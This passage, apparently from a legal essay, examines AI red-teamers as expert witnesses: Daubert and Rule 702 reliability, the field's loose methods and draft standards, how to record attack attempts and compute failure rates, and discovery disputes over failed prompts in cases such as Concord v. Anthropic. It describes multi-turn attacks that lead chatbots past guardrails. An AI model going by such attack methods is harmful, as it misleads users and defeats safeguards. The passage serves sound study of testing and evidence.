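In the second lawsuit, *Curling v. Raffensperger*, voters and an election-security group challenged the machines themselves. They sued in 2017 over the paperless machines Georgia then used, and later challenged the replacement, a touchscreen device that prints a ballot with the voter's choices in readable text and in a QR code. The scanner counts votes from the QR code.

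*Curling v. Raffensperger*, a 2023 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, contains a good early example of a finding that requires little trust in the person who made it. In August 2016, a security specialist named Logan Lamb discovered that he could download gigabytes of election data, and files on individual voters, through the public website of the center that ran the State's election server. Six months later, a colleague did the same and the host university's security staff confirmed the problem, so Lamb's qualifications hardly mattered by then. But his discovery alone could not show whether anyone hostile had accessed the data before him.

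Fulton County then provided one of the new touchscreen devices, along with a ballot scanner and other equipment. Halderman and an assistant spent several weeks studying the equipment and building working demonstrations of attacks. His July 2021 report listed seven vulnerabilities. One would let an attacker change the QR code on a printed ballot while leaving the readable text as the voter intended. Another would let someone with brief physical access install malicious software on the touchscreen device.

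Judge Amy Totenberg wrote that, "at least at this juncture", he had supplied appropriate evidence and analysis for the seven vulnerabilities. His main conclusions went further than those, and they needed other support:

- He concluded that the new devices were as easy to compromise as the old ones, or easier. This compares two systems, so it needs evidence about the old machines as well as the new.
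- He inferred that the makers had paid too little attention to security when they designed and tested the device. The flaws are some evidence of that, but a careful developer can miss things too, and testing a finished product does not show how its makers worked.
- He described the people who might exploit the flaws as "likely to attack future elections in Georgia". No amount of work on the device could establish this. The judge pointed to a Senate committee's 2019 report that Russian operatives had scanned election-related infrastructure in all fifty states, and to an indictment alleging that one had visited the websites of some Georgia counties.

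The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reviewed his report and confirmed many of the vulnerabilities in June 2022, but said it had found "no evidence that these vulnerabilities have been exploited in any elections". These findings are consistent, because a vulnerability can exist without anyone having exploited it. CISA added that an attacker would need physical access to a voting device or the election management system, or some other way to alter files before officials loaded them. Many of the precautions it recommended were already standard practice in places that used the devices.

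Halderman's tests could not show how hard it is to get that access, because a county had given him the equipment. Starting in January 2021, a group of political activists and hired consultants gained unauthorized access to voting equipment in Georgia's Coffee County, copied software and data, and shared them over the internet. CISA did not know about this when it issued its advice. The breach made it easier to believe that outsiders could get access, and the plaintiffs' experts said that the copied software raised the risk of a future attack. But the breach was not evidence that anyone had used Halderman's seven flaws to change a vote.

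The plaintiffs did not necessarily need such evidence. They claimed that serious security weaknesses burdened their right to vote, so it mattered what an attacker could do. An injured customer suing over a bookcase, by contrast, has to prove something that already happened. Proof that an attack is possible may therefore be central to one lawsuit and nearly irrelevant to another, so the State's complaint about the word "could" has no general answer.

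The November 2023 order decided whether the case should go to trial. At that stage a court has to view the evidence in the light most favorable to the side resisting the motion, here the plaintiffs, and the judge said expressly that her account of the background made no findings of fact. She refused to end the case on the main claims, set a trial without a jury for January 2024, and warned that the plaintiffs carried "a heavy burden". According to the docket entry for Totenberg (2023), in *Curling et al v. Kemp et al*, the order disposed of three motions, all for summary judgment. None sought to exclude Halderman, so although his report helped get the plaintiffs to trial, which is some sign that the judge took it seriously, the order is not a ruling that his testimony met Rule 702.

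### A hacked Jeep and no proven injury

In 2015, *Wired* described how security researchers had hacked a Jeep Cherokee through its infotainment system while a *Wired* journalist was driving it. The hack was evidence that an attacker could break into that model of car, and it was about as convincing as the voting-machine demonstrations.

The manufacturer, FCA (formerly Chrysler), recalled the affected vehicles and offered a free software update, which federal regulators concluded had removed the vulnerability. According to Justia's summary of *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022), nobody successfully hacked any other vehicle. Four people sued anyway, on behalf of everyone who had bought or leased certain vehicles from the 2013 to 2015 model years. They said they would have paid less had they known about the flaw, but they didn't claim that anyone had hacked their own cars.

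FCA tried to stop the case early by asking the Supreme Court to hear it. According to the Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Declines Connected Vehicle Lawsuit*, the company argued that any future harm depended on speculation about what hackers might do, and that calling the harm an "overpayment" was a way around the rules on who may sue. The Court declined to take the case without deciding whether these arguments were right.

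The case ended on standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have a real stake in the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia set out the usual test in *Fair Fight Action, Inc. v. Raffensperger* (2021). The plaintiff must have a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused and that a court ruling is likely to remedy. If the plaintiff lacks standing, a federal court has no power to decide the case.

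In March 2020 the trial judge dismissed the Jeep lawsuit on that ground. Faegre Drinker's *Vehicle Hacking Class Action Runs Out of Gas in Illinois Court* (2020) reports that she found the claims about hacking too hypothetical. By then both sides had finished gathering evidence, experts were already at work, and earlier rulings on standing had favored the plaintiffs, as Proskauer's *Jeep Drivers' Claims Come to a Screeching Halt* describes.

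In a 2022 opinion by Chief Judge Sykes, the Seventh Circuit affirmed for a more mundane reason. Once the defendants challenged the facts behind the claimed injury, the plaintiffs had to produce evidence of it, but they kept relying on their allegations and legal arguments. Their expert reports discussed overpayment, but according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Class Claims Based Upon Speculative Hacking Risk*, the plaintiffs first relied on those parts on appeal, which was too late.

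In *Flynn*, the hack wasn't evidence that buyers had overpaid, which the plaintiffs had to prove. Overpayment depends on prices and what customers knew, and the researchers who broke into the Jeep had no special insight into either. The decision was not about the reliability of hackers as experts, so it would be a mistake to cite it as showing that courts distrust controlled demonstrations. The Seventh Circuit also did not hold that a security flaw can never lower a car's value.

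A plaintiff doesn't always need a figure to show an injury. In *Fair Fight*, the State objected that the voting-rights groups could not say exactly how much money or staff time they had diverted to deal with its policies, but the judge said that testimony identifying the diversion was enough. The Jeep owners, by contrast, had given the trial judge no evidence of overpayment.

### Putting the opinion into words

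If the red-teamer in the bookcase case wrote, "In my professional experience this chatbot is dangerous, and proper testing would have prevented the accident," she would be making three claims that her transcripts don't support: one about ordinary use, one about what other testers would have found, and one about causation.

She could write this instead: "I tested the September version through the shop's public chat window. I sent the same thirty messages in each of ten conversations, and in seven it advised me to leave the strap off. I wrote those messages over two afternoons, knowing about the accident. I don't know how often customers write anything similar, and I haven't seen the injured customer's conversation."

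The customer's lawyer may find this modest opinion disappointing, because the shop can argue that it is irrelevant. That argument might succeed if the shop already admits that its chatbot sometimes gives bad advice about straps. But if the shop insists that the chatbot always tells people to use the strap, the opinion directly contradicts it. The red-teamer needs to ask the lawyer what the two sides disagree about before she starts testing, so that she can choose the right wording.

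Stating the conclusions separately also gives the judge more options. A judge could let the red-teamer describe her ten conversations but exclude her opinion on what caused the accident, much as the trial judge in *Frazier* admitted only part of Tressel's testimony. If a single sentence contains both, they are harder to separate, and the judge may exclude the careful part of her work along with the guess.

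## Comparing the work with the field's own practice

Once a red-teamer has stated her opinion precisely, a judge can compare the work behind it with what other red-teamers do. That comparison weakened Carlson's testimony, because tire examiners had a technical literature and the Supreme Court found no indication that anyone else used his two-sign test. The comparison is harder in AI red-teaming because red-teamers work in many different ways and have few written standards. A witness could faithfully follow one established practice while most of her colleagues do something else.

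### A field with many methods

Feffer and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and found no agreement on the scope or structure of red-teaming, or on how to assess it. The six exercises they studied tested models such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Some organizations tested once, and others worked in rounds, using early results to decide where to look next. One team investigated risks to national security, while others had goals as broad as finding "harmful" behavior.

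The 104 research papers in the survey varied even more. In 20 of them, people wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Another 42 added AI models that generated attacks or looked for errors in the replies, 14 used a program that kept altering a prompt until the system failed, and 28 targeted one part of a system, such as a step in its training. Researchers also disagreed about whether an attacker could only type messages or could tamper with the training data.

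Some of this variety is reasonable, since a search for national-security risks should look different from a search for rude replies. In all six exercises, red-teamers found harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. This is evidence that red-teamers find problems, but the survey relied on public reports, and companies have little reason to publicize an exercise that found nothing.

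A lawyer who wanted to show general acceptance might point to a survey, cited by Feffer and colleagues, of staff at labs trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). In that survey, 98 percent agreed that such labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. This shows that people in the field accept hiring red-teamers, but a judge would need to know whether they accept a particular way of doing the work, which the survey figure doesn't show.

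The 2024 survey ends with questions for anyone planning an exercise, including which version of the model the team will test, what kind of attacker it has in mind, why it chose its members, what would count as success, and whether someone else could reproduce the work. These would make good questions for cross-examination. But Feffer and colleagues offered them as a starting point for discussion, so a red-teamer who can't answer one hasn't broken a rule of her profession.

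### How practitioners choose and judge attacks

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* describes in more detail how some red-teamers work. The researchers searched public repositories for collections of attack prompts, invited 76 of the people behind them and interviewed the 22 who accepted. Twelve had built their own collections and ten had reused existing ones.

Fifteen of the participants were PhD students, one was an undergraduate and one was still in high school, so the group was not typical of professional witnesses. Of 16 people invited from industry, only three agreed to take part. The study also left out work on security exploits. It appeared in 2026, but at least some of the interviews probably took place in 2024, because one participant said the field was about a year and a half old, counting from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The study is good evidence of how academics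 build and use test collections, but much weaker evidence of what a paid red-teamer does for a client.

Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and focused on how often attacks succeeded and how varied they were. The other two treated it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech, using labels fixed in advance.

Nineteen participants studied single messages, and only three studied longer conversations. The red-teamer in the bookcase case used a thirty-message conversation, which would put her in a small minority. Holding that against her without asking why she did it would be a mistake. The study cites research in which certain models were 71 percent more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English, so her method may be the better one. Carlson's two-sign test was also unusual, but he had no comparable evidence that it worked.

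Participants often chose prompts because they were available or because earlier papers had used them. Reusing a collection from earlier papers let participants compare their results fairly, but it also meant adopting that collection's definition of harm. A few made their own changes. One participant deleted 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used collection, because its labels didn't match his understanding of copyright violation.

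A judge should therefore be careful about agreement between red-teamers. If ten of them use the same definition of harm because they all downloaded the same file, their agreement adds little to the judgment of whoever wrote the file.

Participants also struggled to tell whether an attack had worked. A model might refuse and then answer anyway, or give bomb-making instructions that wouldn't work. An attack might succeed once and fail the next time. Most participants used AI models or other software to score replies, partly because there were too many to read. One complained that a well-known scoring tool could give different scores for the same prompt. Eight added some human checking, but most participants described no particular criteria for choosing the checkers.

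None of the 22 participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. In the bookcase case, someone who knows about furniture would have to say whether a strap is unnecessary on a stone wall. One participant had perhaps the best habit in the study: he began by asking what the application was for and chose his test data accordingly. A judge could reasonably expect a red-teamer to do the same, though it isn't yet a rule.

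### Standards in force and standards still in draft

A published standard for red-teaming would give judges something firmer to compare a witness with. Two international standards organizations, ISO and IEC, have started one, ISO/IEC 42119-7. According to its scope, it will define terms, help testers identify risks and objectives, and cover methods for planning and carrying out red-teaming. The project began in April 2025, and *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, its entry at the German standards institute DIN, still listed it as a planned document in late August 2026. No witness can have followed the finished standard yet, and a lawyer who quotes a draft should identify it as a draft.

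A companion document on judging the quality of text-generating systems, including by red-teaming, is also only a working draft, according to ISO. It builds on the unfinished red-teaming standard. The closest published part of the series is a general overview of AI testing (ISO, 2025). It applies an older family of software-testing standards to AI, and its guidance is that testers should choose techniques according to the system's risks. A red-teamer could cite it to explain why she concentrated on safety advice, but it wouldn't show that her thirty messages were a sound way to test that advice.

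Government guidance also leaves most of the method unspecified. Feffer and colleagues read the comments that companies and others sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and found that even firms with red-teaming experience wanted concrete guidance. NIST's voluntary *Generative AI Profile* (2024) distinguishes red teams made up of specialists, members of the public or a mixture, and suggests uses for red-teaming, but leaves the choice of attacks to the team. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute issued principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. They call for developers to state what a safeguard must achieve and gather evidence that it does, which is more a way to organize an argument than a procedure for attacking a model.

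The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is more demanding. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to evaluate them rigorously, and the Code lists red-teaming as one of several suitable methods. It also calls for evaluators with relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or equivalent research experience. These examples describe an evaluator's background and don't require her to show that she can find flaws.

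Another European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, requires security testing before an AI system's release and encourages developers to use independent testers with relevant expertise, according to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. HackerOne sells such testing, so it has an interest in reading the standard as demanding more of it. Even on HackerOne's reading, a developer could comply with mediocre testing.

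### What the new audit laws require

Two states have recently passed laws about people who check AI systems. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the first state law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The audit requirement applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It starts on January 1, 2028.

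The auditor checks whether a developer complied with its own published safety framework. According to a summary of the Act by Carahsoft, a technology reseller, the auditor must be "qualified" and independent, with no financial interest in the developer. The word "qualified" leaves open how an auditor would show skill. An auditor could also confirm that a company followed its testing plan without attacking the model.

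California's law regulates the auditors themselves in more detail. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit from January 1, 2029 without registering with the state. The people assigned to an audit must together have "the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary" to do it. They must follow widely recognized standards where suitable ones exist. Auditors must list any certifications they hold, but the law doesn't require them to hold one or pass a test. That could change, because the state agency may add professional standards on competence later.

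A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A red-teamer who attacks a chatbot for an injured customer's lawyer would probably not be conducting one. If she registers because of her other work, the lawyer shouldn't emphasize it, since the registry must carry a notice that registration is not a state endorsement.

The law could still be useful in court because each auditor must file a standard operating procedure, which the state will publish with trade secrets removed. The procedure must explain the basis for any claim the auditor makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. If a registered red-teamer later testifies, the other side can compare what she did for the lawsuit with the procedure she filed before it, a record Carlson's opponents did not have.

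A second California law provides for independent verification organizations with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must act by January 1, 2028 on selecting and regulating them. Working groups will help identify the standards, so it isn't yet clear what an organization will have to demonstrate. An earlier version of the bill would have mattered much more in lawsuits like the bookcase case, because it created a presumption that a developer had taken reasonable care if its system was certified when the injury happened. The official summary of the enacted version contains no such presumption.

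Auditing and red-teaming are also different jobs. Feffer and colleagues, describing red-teaming in computer security, quote earlier writers who warned that it "is not an audit", because people may share less about weaknesses if they think they are being inspected. Someone good at checking compliance may be poor at finding new failures, and vice versa. A judge should therefore ask what an auditor's experience consisted of before accepting it as a basis for an opinion about attacks.

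### Would other red-teamers accept her preparation?

*Kumho Tire* suggested asking whether an expert who relies on experience, such as a perfume tester, prepared in a way that others in the field would accept. For red-teamers, formal credentials only partly answer that question. ISACA, an association of technology auditors, offers an AI audit credential with a multiple-choice exam, which mainly tests knowledge. OffSec's OSCP, a long-established credential in ordinary computer hacking, requires candidates to break into prepared machines and write a report. This tests skill, but at a different task, and candidates know that the machines have vulnerabilities to find.

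One of the 22 people in the interview study ran contests in which participants tried to break AI models, and one contest produced more than two million interactions. Doing well in such a contest shows other practitioners that a red-teamer can make models fail, but not that she can tell how often customers will meet the same failure.

A witness's years of experience need similar care. Six participants in the interview study had worked on red-teaming for about two years and seven for one year, while many had only a few months. A witness with five years would seem very experienced by comparison. But experience improves judgment most when people find out whether they were right. A red-teamer learns at once whether an attack worked, so she can get better at attacking. If she predicts that customers will be harmed, she may never hear what happened, so five years of work may not have made her any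 better at such predictions.

So a judge assessing another red-teamer's preparation might ask her how many customer-service chatbots she has attacked, whether anyone repeated her findings, and whether any client told her which of her warnings proved correct. Two red-teamers with very different training could answer these questions well, and a string of certificates wouldn't make up for bad answers.

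### Would she have told an employer the same thing?

The Supreme Court noted that nobody claimed Carlson would have told Michelin, on the same grounds, that a similar tire was defective. If the furniture shop had hired the red-teamer before the accident and she had found the bad advice about straps, she would surely have reported it, because any client would want to know about seven failures in ten repeats. Her first conclusion, that this version gave the bad advice after these messages, therefore passes this test easily.

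Some of the other conclusions she might offer have no counterpart in her ordinary work. An employer doesn't normally ask a red-teamer whether a different tester would have found the same flaw, or whether the flaw caused a particular injury two months earlier. She therefore can't show that she would reach those conclusions on the same grounds at work. Her everyday practice doesn't support them, though they may still be correct.

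Over-reporting is more acceptable at work than in court, even when the red-teamer reaches the same conclusion in both. If she flags a doubtful reply for an employer, an engineer can look into it in an hour, so it makes sense to report too much. A jury can't have the chatbot tested again. This is a concern because one participant in the interview study said that jailbreaks (attacks that get past a model's safeguards) "aren't always as harmful as they seem". Listing every suspicious reply may be good practice at work, but telling a jury that each one is a dangerous failure would go beyond that practice.

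An employer can also push a red-teamer the other way, toward understating risk. None of the six exercises in the 2024 survey led a company to hold back a model, and Feffer and colleagues suggest that internal teams may never recommend doing so because of conflicts of interest. A red-teamer might therefore write "moderate concern" for her employer and "serious danger" for a court without exaggerating the second time. She would still have to explain the difference, and the other side will attribute it to the fee the lawyer is paying her.

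Her old reports would help settle this. If she always repeated an attack ten times before calling it a failure, the judge can check whether she did so here. If she has never called a whole system "unsafe" because of one flaw, she should have a good reason for doing so here. Clients may want the reports kept confidential, but a court can limit who sees them, and she could at least offer examples with the names removed.

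### Can such a loose practice vouch for anyone?

The case against relying on the field's practice is quite strong. A red-teamer can choose her own attacks, definition of failure, scorer and stopping point, and almost any combination will match something published. Saying that she followed accepted practice therefore rules out very little. Red-teamers don't yet share a practice, and even if they did, it might be unreliable, as *Kumho Tire*'s astrology example shows.

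Rule 702 doesn't require a field to be old or its members to agree. General acceptance has been only one factor since *Daubert*, and the advisory committee's 2000 note allows for competing methods within a field. If judges excluded every witness from an unsettled field, courts would have no expert help with new technology when people understand it least.

The comparison with astrology is also unfair to red-teamers in one important respect. The shop's expert can resend the red-teamer's thirty messages, whereas an astrologer can't give a skeptic any way to rerun a horoscope and see whether it comes true. Disagreements about how to search for flaws hardly matter when the claim is that she found one and other people can examine it.

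The objection applies much more strongly to her broader judgments. Suppose she testifies that the chatbot is unusually easy to break compared with others she has tested. Other red-teamers may routinely make such comparisons, but the surveys and standards don't show that they make them correctly. The judge would need evidence of which chatbots she compared, how hard she tried to break each one, and whether anyone has checked her rankings. Without that evidence, she would be relying on her field's reputation, which it hasn't earned for this kind of claim. That may be hard on a good red-teamer whose clients never told her how her predictions turned out, but the side offering her testimony has to show that it is reliable.

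## Recording attack strategies so that others can check them

A red-teamer can answer many doubts about her field by showing exactly what she did. The other side's expert can then resend her messages, count her failed attempts and challenge her reasoning. She can't show this if she kept records of only the attacks that worked.

### Why strategies go unrecorded

Some of a red-teamer's skill is hard to put into words. She may notice that a chatbot's refusals are getting shorter and change her approach before she can say why. Each message depends on the last reply, so she improvises, and stopping to take notes breaks her concentration. Failed attempts seem not worth recording at the time because clients pay to hear about flaws. Publishing a working attack also gives it to people who would misuse it.

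Feffer and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting a red-teaming exercise. Companies withheld examples from some exercises, including one on national security, because they considered the details too sensitive to release.

These reasons are understandable, but missing records make testimony harder to check in court. If the red-teamer in the bookcase case loses the transcript, the jury has only her word that the chatbot told her to leave the strap off. She could honestly misremember a hedged reply as a definite one.

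If she throws away her failed attempts, nobody can tell whether seven bad replies came from ten conversations or seven hundred. She may also mislead herself. Suppose she tries 200 differently worded conversations once each, and the chatbot gives the bad advice 2 percent of the time regardless of the wording. She should expect about four bad replies. If she keeps only those four, she may mistake their wordings for four effective techniques and sincerely explain to a jury why each one works.

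The advisory committee's 2000 note to Rule 702 requires a witness who relies mainly on experience to explain how that experience led to her conclusion. A red-teamer can't do this if she forgets why she chose her attacks.

### What to write down, and when

For a new round of testing on the bookcase advice, she could build up a sufficient record in this order:

1. The question and the stopping rule. "Does this version ever tell a user to leave the strap off a tall bookcase? I will stop after 200 conversations or two afternoons, whichever comes first." She sends someone a dated copy before she starts.
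2. The system. She notes the version, the date and time, her account, the safeguards in place and any settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words). Through a public chat window she may not be able to see all of these, and she should write down which ones she couldn't see.
3. The instructions. She keeps what the lawyer asked her to look for and what she already knew about the accident.
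4. Every attempt, from the first message to the last reply, including the failed, dull and interrupted ones. Software can save these automatically.
5. The scoring rule. She defines bad advice before she counts any, with a separate category for doubtful replies.
6. Repeat trials. She sends the same messages in a number of new conversations that she fixed in advance.
7. Her reasons. She writes a line whenever she changes direction, before she sees the result: "Trying a long friendly chat. Three other shops' chatbots dropped their rules this way."

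The reasons come last on the list, but she writes them throughout.

A red-teamer can still improvise, which she may consider necessary for discovering anything new, if she divides the work in two. First she searches however she likes while software saves everything. Then she repeats whatever she found under fixed rules. Others can use the saved search to judge how hard the flaw was to find, and the repeats to see how often it recurs.

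Her notes are probably the weakest part of this record. People are often wrong about why they did something, and a red-teamer who expects to testify may write her notes to persuade a jury. But she can't have adjusted a note to fit a result she hadn't seen, and the other side can ask to see her reports on those three other chatbots.

She should keep the raw conversations even if she writes a good summary. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) describe a DNA-analysis program, FST, that ignored some weakly informative parts of the DNA, which made defendants look more likely to be guilty. The program's documentation did not reveal this, and reviewers discovered it in the source code. A summary such as "varied conversational attacks" could unintentionally leave out an equally important choice.

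### Three bad replies in fifty

Suppose the red-teamer finds another way to get the bad advice, in a conversation of only four messages. She repeats it in 50 new conversations, and the chatbot gives the bad advice in 3 of them. She leaves the original conversation out of the count, since she chose it because it had worked.

The three transcripts prove that the bad advice is possible, and the 47 good replies don't weaken that claim at all. Her best estimate of the rate is 3/50, or 6 percent, but by chance she could easily have seen one bad reply or five. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit her result reasonably well. The upper end is the rate *p* at which she would have had only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing three bad replies or fewer:

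(1 − *p*)^50 + 50*p*(1 − *p*)^49 + 1,225*p*²(1 − *p*)^48 + 19,600*p*³(1 − *p*)^47 = 0.025

The solution is about 0.165. The lower end is the rate at which she would have had a 2.5 percent chance of seeing three or more, about 0.013. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1.3 to 16.5 percent, and that range applies only to people who send these four messages. She can safely testify that the chatbot gave the advice in 3 of 50 repeats. If she testifies that it does so "6 percent of the time", she should also give the range.

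This calculation assumes that she decided beforehand to run 50 repeats. If she had kept going until the third bad reply, and it came on the fiftieth try, a standard estimate of the rate would be 2/49, or about 4 percent. The transcripts would be the same either way, so the judge would need her dated plan to know which calculation applies.

Recording the numbers also protects her from an unfair challenge. Suppose the shop's expert sends the same four messages ten times and gets ten good replies. If the true rate of bad replies is 6 percent, that would happen more than half the time (0.94^10 is about 0.54), so the expert's result hardly contradicts hers.

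### When nobody can repeat the attack exactly

The other side's expert could still measure the tire Carlson had examined, but the chatbot a red-teamer tested may no longer be available. Even an unchanged system can reply differently to the same messages, because language models usually generate words partly at random. Companies also update models, sometimes without announcing it, and retire old ones. Cen and colleagues list the loss of old versions as a barrier to proving a case about AI, and they report that parties also fight over whether companies must keep versions and logs.

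Repeat trials can help her detect an unannounced update to the model. Suppose her thirty-message conversation produced bad advice in seven of ten tries, and a month later it produces none in ten. If nothing had changed and the seven bad replies had fallen at random among the twenty tries, all seven would land in the first ten only about once in 650 times. Something has probably changed, although it could be her account or the shop's settings rather than the model.

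She learns much less from the same comparison for the four-message conversation. If she gets no bad advice in fifty new tries, all three bad replies will have come in the first fifty, which would happen by chance about 12 percent of the time. She could also send a fixed set of harmless questions at the start and end of every session, since a sudden difference in the answers suggests that someone changed the system in between.

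If the model version a red-teamer tested is gone, the best substitute for rerunning her attacks is a copy of her conversations made by someone else. The company's servers may hold dated copies, which nobody could accuse her of editing. It would also help if the other side's expert had watched her repeat the attacks, or repeated some of them, while the version was still available. That is a reason to tell the lawyer about a finding quickly. Testing a similar version that still runs gives weaker evidence, because the two may behave differently.

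Logs of ordinary use can also replace some tests. Music publishers sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, over song lyrics, and in May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered it to produce a random sample of five million prompts and replies. According to the court's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), the sample-size calculation assumed that 0.006 percent of all exchanges would be relevant, or about 300 in the sample. That is enough to estimate the relevant share to within roughly 11 percent of its value.

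Companies may delete logs, so a lawyer who needs them should ask for them early. In July 2026, a federal judge ordered Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million prompts and outputs (Mealey's, *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says*, 2026).

### What a retained expert must disclose

Rule 26(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure normally requires an expert whom a party hires to testify to prepare and sign a written report. The report must contain all the opinions she will give, "the basis and reasons for them", and the facts or data she considered. It must also include her exhibits, her qualifications and recent publications, the cases in which she has recently testified, and her fee. If she leaves an opinion out, the judge can stop her from giving it at trial.

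According to Schachtman Law's *Discovery of Retained, Testifying Statistician Expert Witnesses (Part 1)*, several courts have read "considered" to cover anything an expert reviews or generates, whether or not she relies on it. On that reading, a red-teamer must hand over her failed attempts as well as her successful ones.

Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* summarizes a narrower reading in *SRH Holdings v. GEICO* (2026), where a Massachusetts federal court limited the phrase to what the expert had actually received or reviewed. That excluded the source data behind some spreadsheets, because the expert had never seen it. A red-teamer has seen her own failures, so she probably couldn't withhold them under this reading either.

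Rule 26 protects drafts of the red-teamer's report and most of what she and the lawyer say to each other. Practical Law (2021) lists the exceptions: her pay, facts or data the lawyer provided that she considered, and assumptions the lawyer provided that she relied on. If the lawyer gives her a list of prompts to try, she should expect the other side to see it.

A lawyer could avoid some of this by having someone else do the search. Lawyers can consult an expert who will never testify, and they may not have to disclose that person, as Expert Institute's *Rule 26, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* notes. The consultant could try 400 conversations and give the testifying red-teamer only the one that worked. She could still measure how often that conversation works by repeating it, but she couldn't testify about how hard it was to find, and she should say where she got it.

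### The fight over failed prompts

Lawyers sometimes do the testing themselves before they sue. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors claimed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission, and they attached ChatGPT's summaries of the books to their complaint. They offered OpenAI the full conversations that produced those summaries. OpenAI also wanted their account details, the prompts that hadn't helped their case and any documents about how they had tested ChatGPT.

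The authors refused, citing the work-product rule, which protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) explains that the other side can get factual material if it has a substantial need and can't obtain the equivalent without undue hardship, but that material revealing a lawyer's opinions or strategy has almost absolute protection.

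In June 2024 Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to hand everything over. eDiscovery Today's *Prompts and Outputs Must Be Produced, Court Rules* (2024) quotes his reasoning. He considered the failed prompts and account settings closer to facts than to legal strategy, and thought the authors had given up any protection by putting some of their results in the complaint. The authors had suggested that OpenAI could run its own tests on ChatGPT, but Illman answered that OpenAI couldn't reproduce their results without their settings and exact wording.

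District Judge Araceli Martinez-Olguin overturned that order on August 8, 2024. She found that the prompts contained the lawyers' "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT" because lawyers had written them (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted*, 2024). She also found that OpenAI had not shown a compelling need for the prompts, and that using some results in the complaint did not waive protection for the rest.

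Illman was right about measurement, since nobody can judge how often an attack works from its successes alone. But his order would also have let OpenAI study how its opponents' lawyers were thinking, which the work-product rule exists to prevent.

The same court worked out a compromise in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, the song-lyrics case. The publishers had already produced 4,659 prompts with their outputs, and Anthropic wanted all the others, with the account, temperature setting, date and time of each. It argued that the publishers couldn't claim infringement was easy if their successes had taken hundreds of failed attempts. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen agreed with *Tremblay* that the lawyers' failed prompts were work product. She refused Anthropic's request as too broad but left room for narrower ones.

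By October the publishers planned to show that Claude's guardrails had failed in their investigators' tests. Van Keulen held that this entitled Anthropic to know how often the guardrails had worked. According to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), she ordered the publishers to find their own prompts in the five-million sample and report how many there were, how many had produced lyrics and how many had not. The wording of the prompts stayed private.

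The publishers then said their investigator and other witnesses would testify that they had got lyrics past the guardrails with prompts "anyone could do". On December 18, 2025, van Keulen ordered the publishers to produce every prompt and output from those witnesses' testing after the lawsuit began, including the failures. The order covered prompts that lawyers had drafted and passed to the witnesses (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Split decision*, 2025). Prompts that the lawyers had used themselves stayed protected. For testing before the lawsuit, which the publishers would use mainly to show ease of use and willfulness, they had to provide only counts.

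According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026), she reasoned that publishers who were "supplying the numerator" had to let Anthropic discover the denominator. The two sides also disagreed about how to count some outputs, such as lyrics that Claude had allegedly made up. She told the publishers to count disputed results separately from clear successes, guardrail refusals and other harmless replies, and admitted that the categories were partly subjective. A red-teamer who scores doubtful replies separately from the start could give those figures without rereading everything.

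These were pretrial rulings about sharing information, all from one federal district. They don't bind other courts or decide whether anyone's testimony is reliable. Still, a red-teamer who will testify should assume that the other side will read her records of failed attempts.

People who test a chatbot without a lawyer's direction may have less protection from disclosure. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), according to Inside Class Actions, the judge held that documents a client had generated with an AI tool on his own initiative were not work product. By that reasoning, the injured customer might have to show the shop any experiments he or she ran at home. The shop could also have to disclose its internal testing. Mondaq reports that a New York federal court rejected OpenAI's claim of attorney-client privilege over summaries of prompts and outputs, in a dispute that included a spreadsheet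 of employees' evaluations.

### Keeping a dangerous attack under seal

A red-teamer may worry that a full record would teach other people the attack. This is a serious concern if the attack gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, but a minor one in the bookcase case, since few people would try to trick a chatbot into giving bad advice about furniture.

Courts deal with this by limiting who may see the record. A protective order lets the parties exchange sensitive material on condition that they keep it confidential. In *Order re Discovery Disputes; Setting Hearing*, Magistrate Judge van Keulen (2025) refused to make the publishers sign a further promise before Anthropic handed over a list of songs, because the protective order in *Concord* already limited the use of highly confidential material to that lawsuit. She also agreed to keep a few details out of the public file because disclosing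 them might harm Anthropic.

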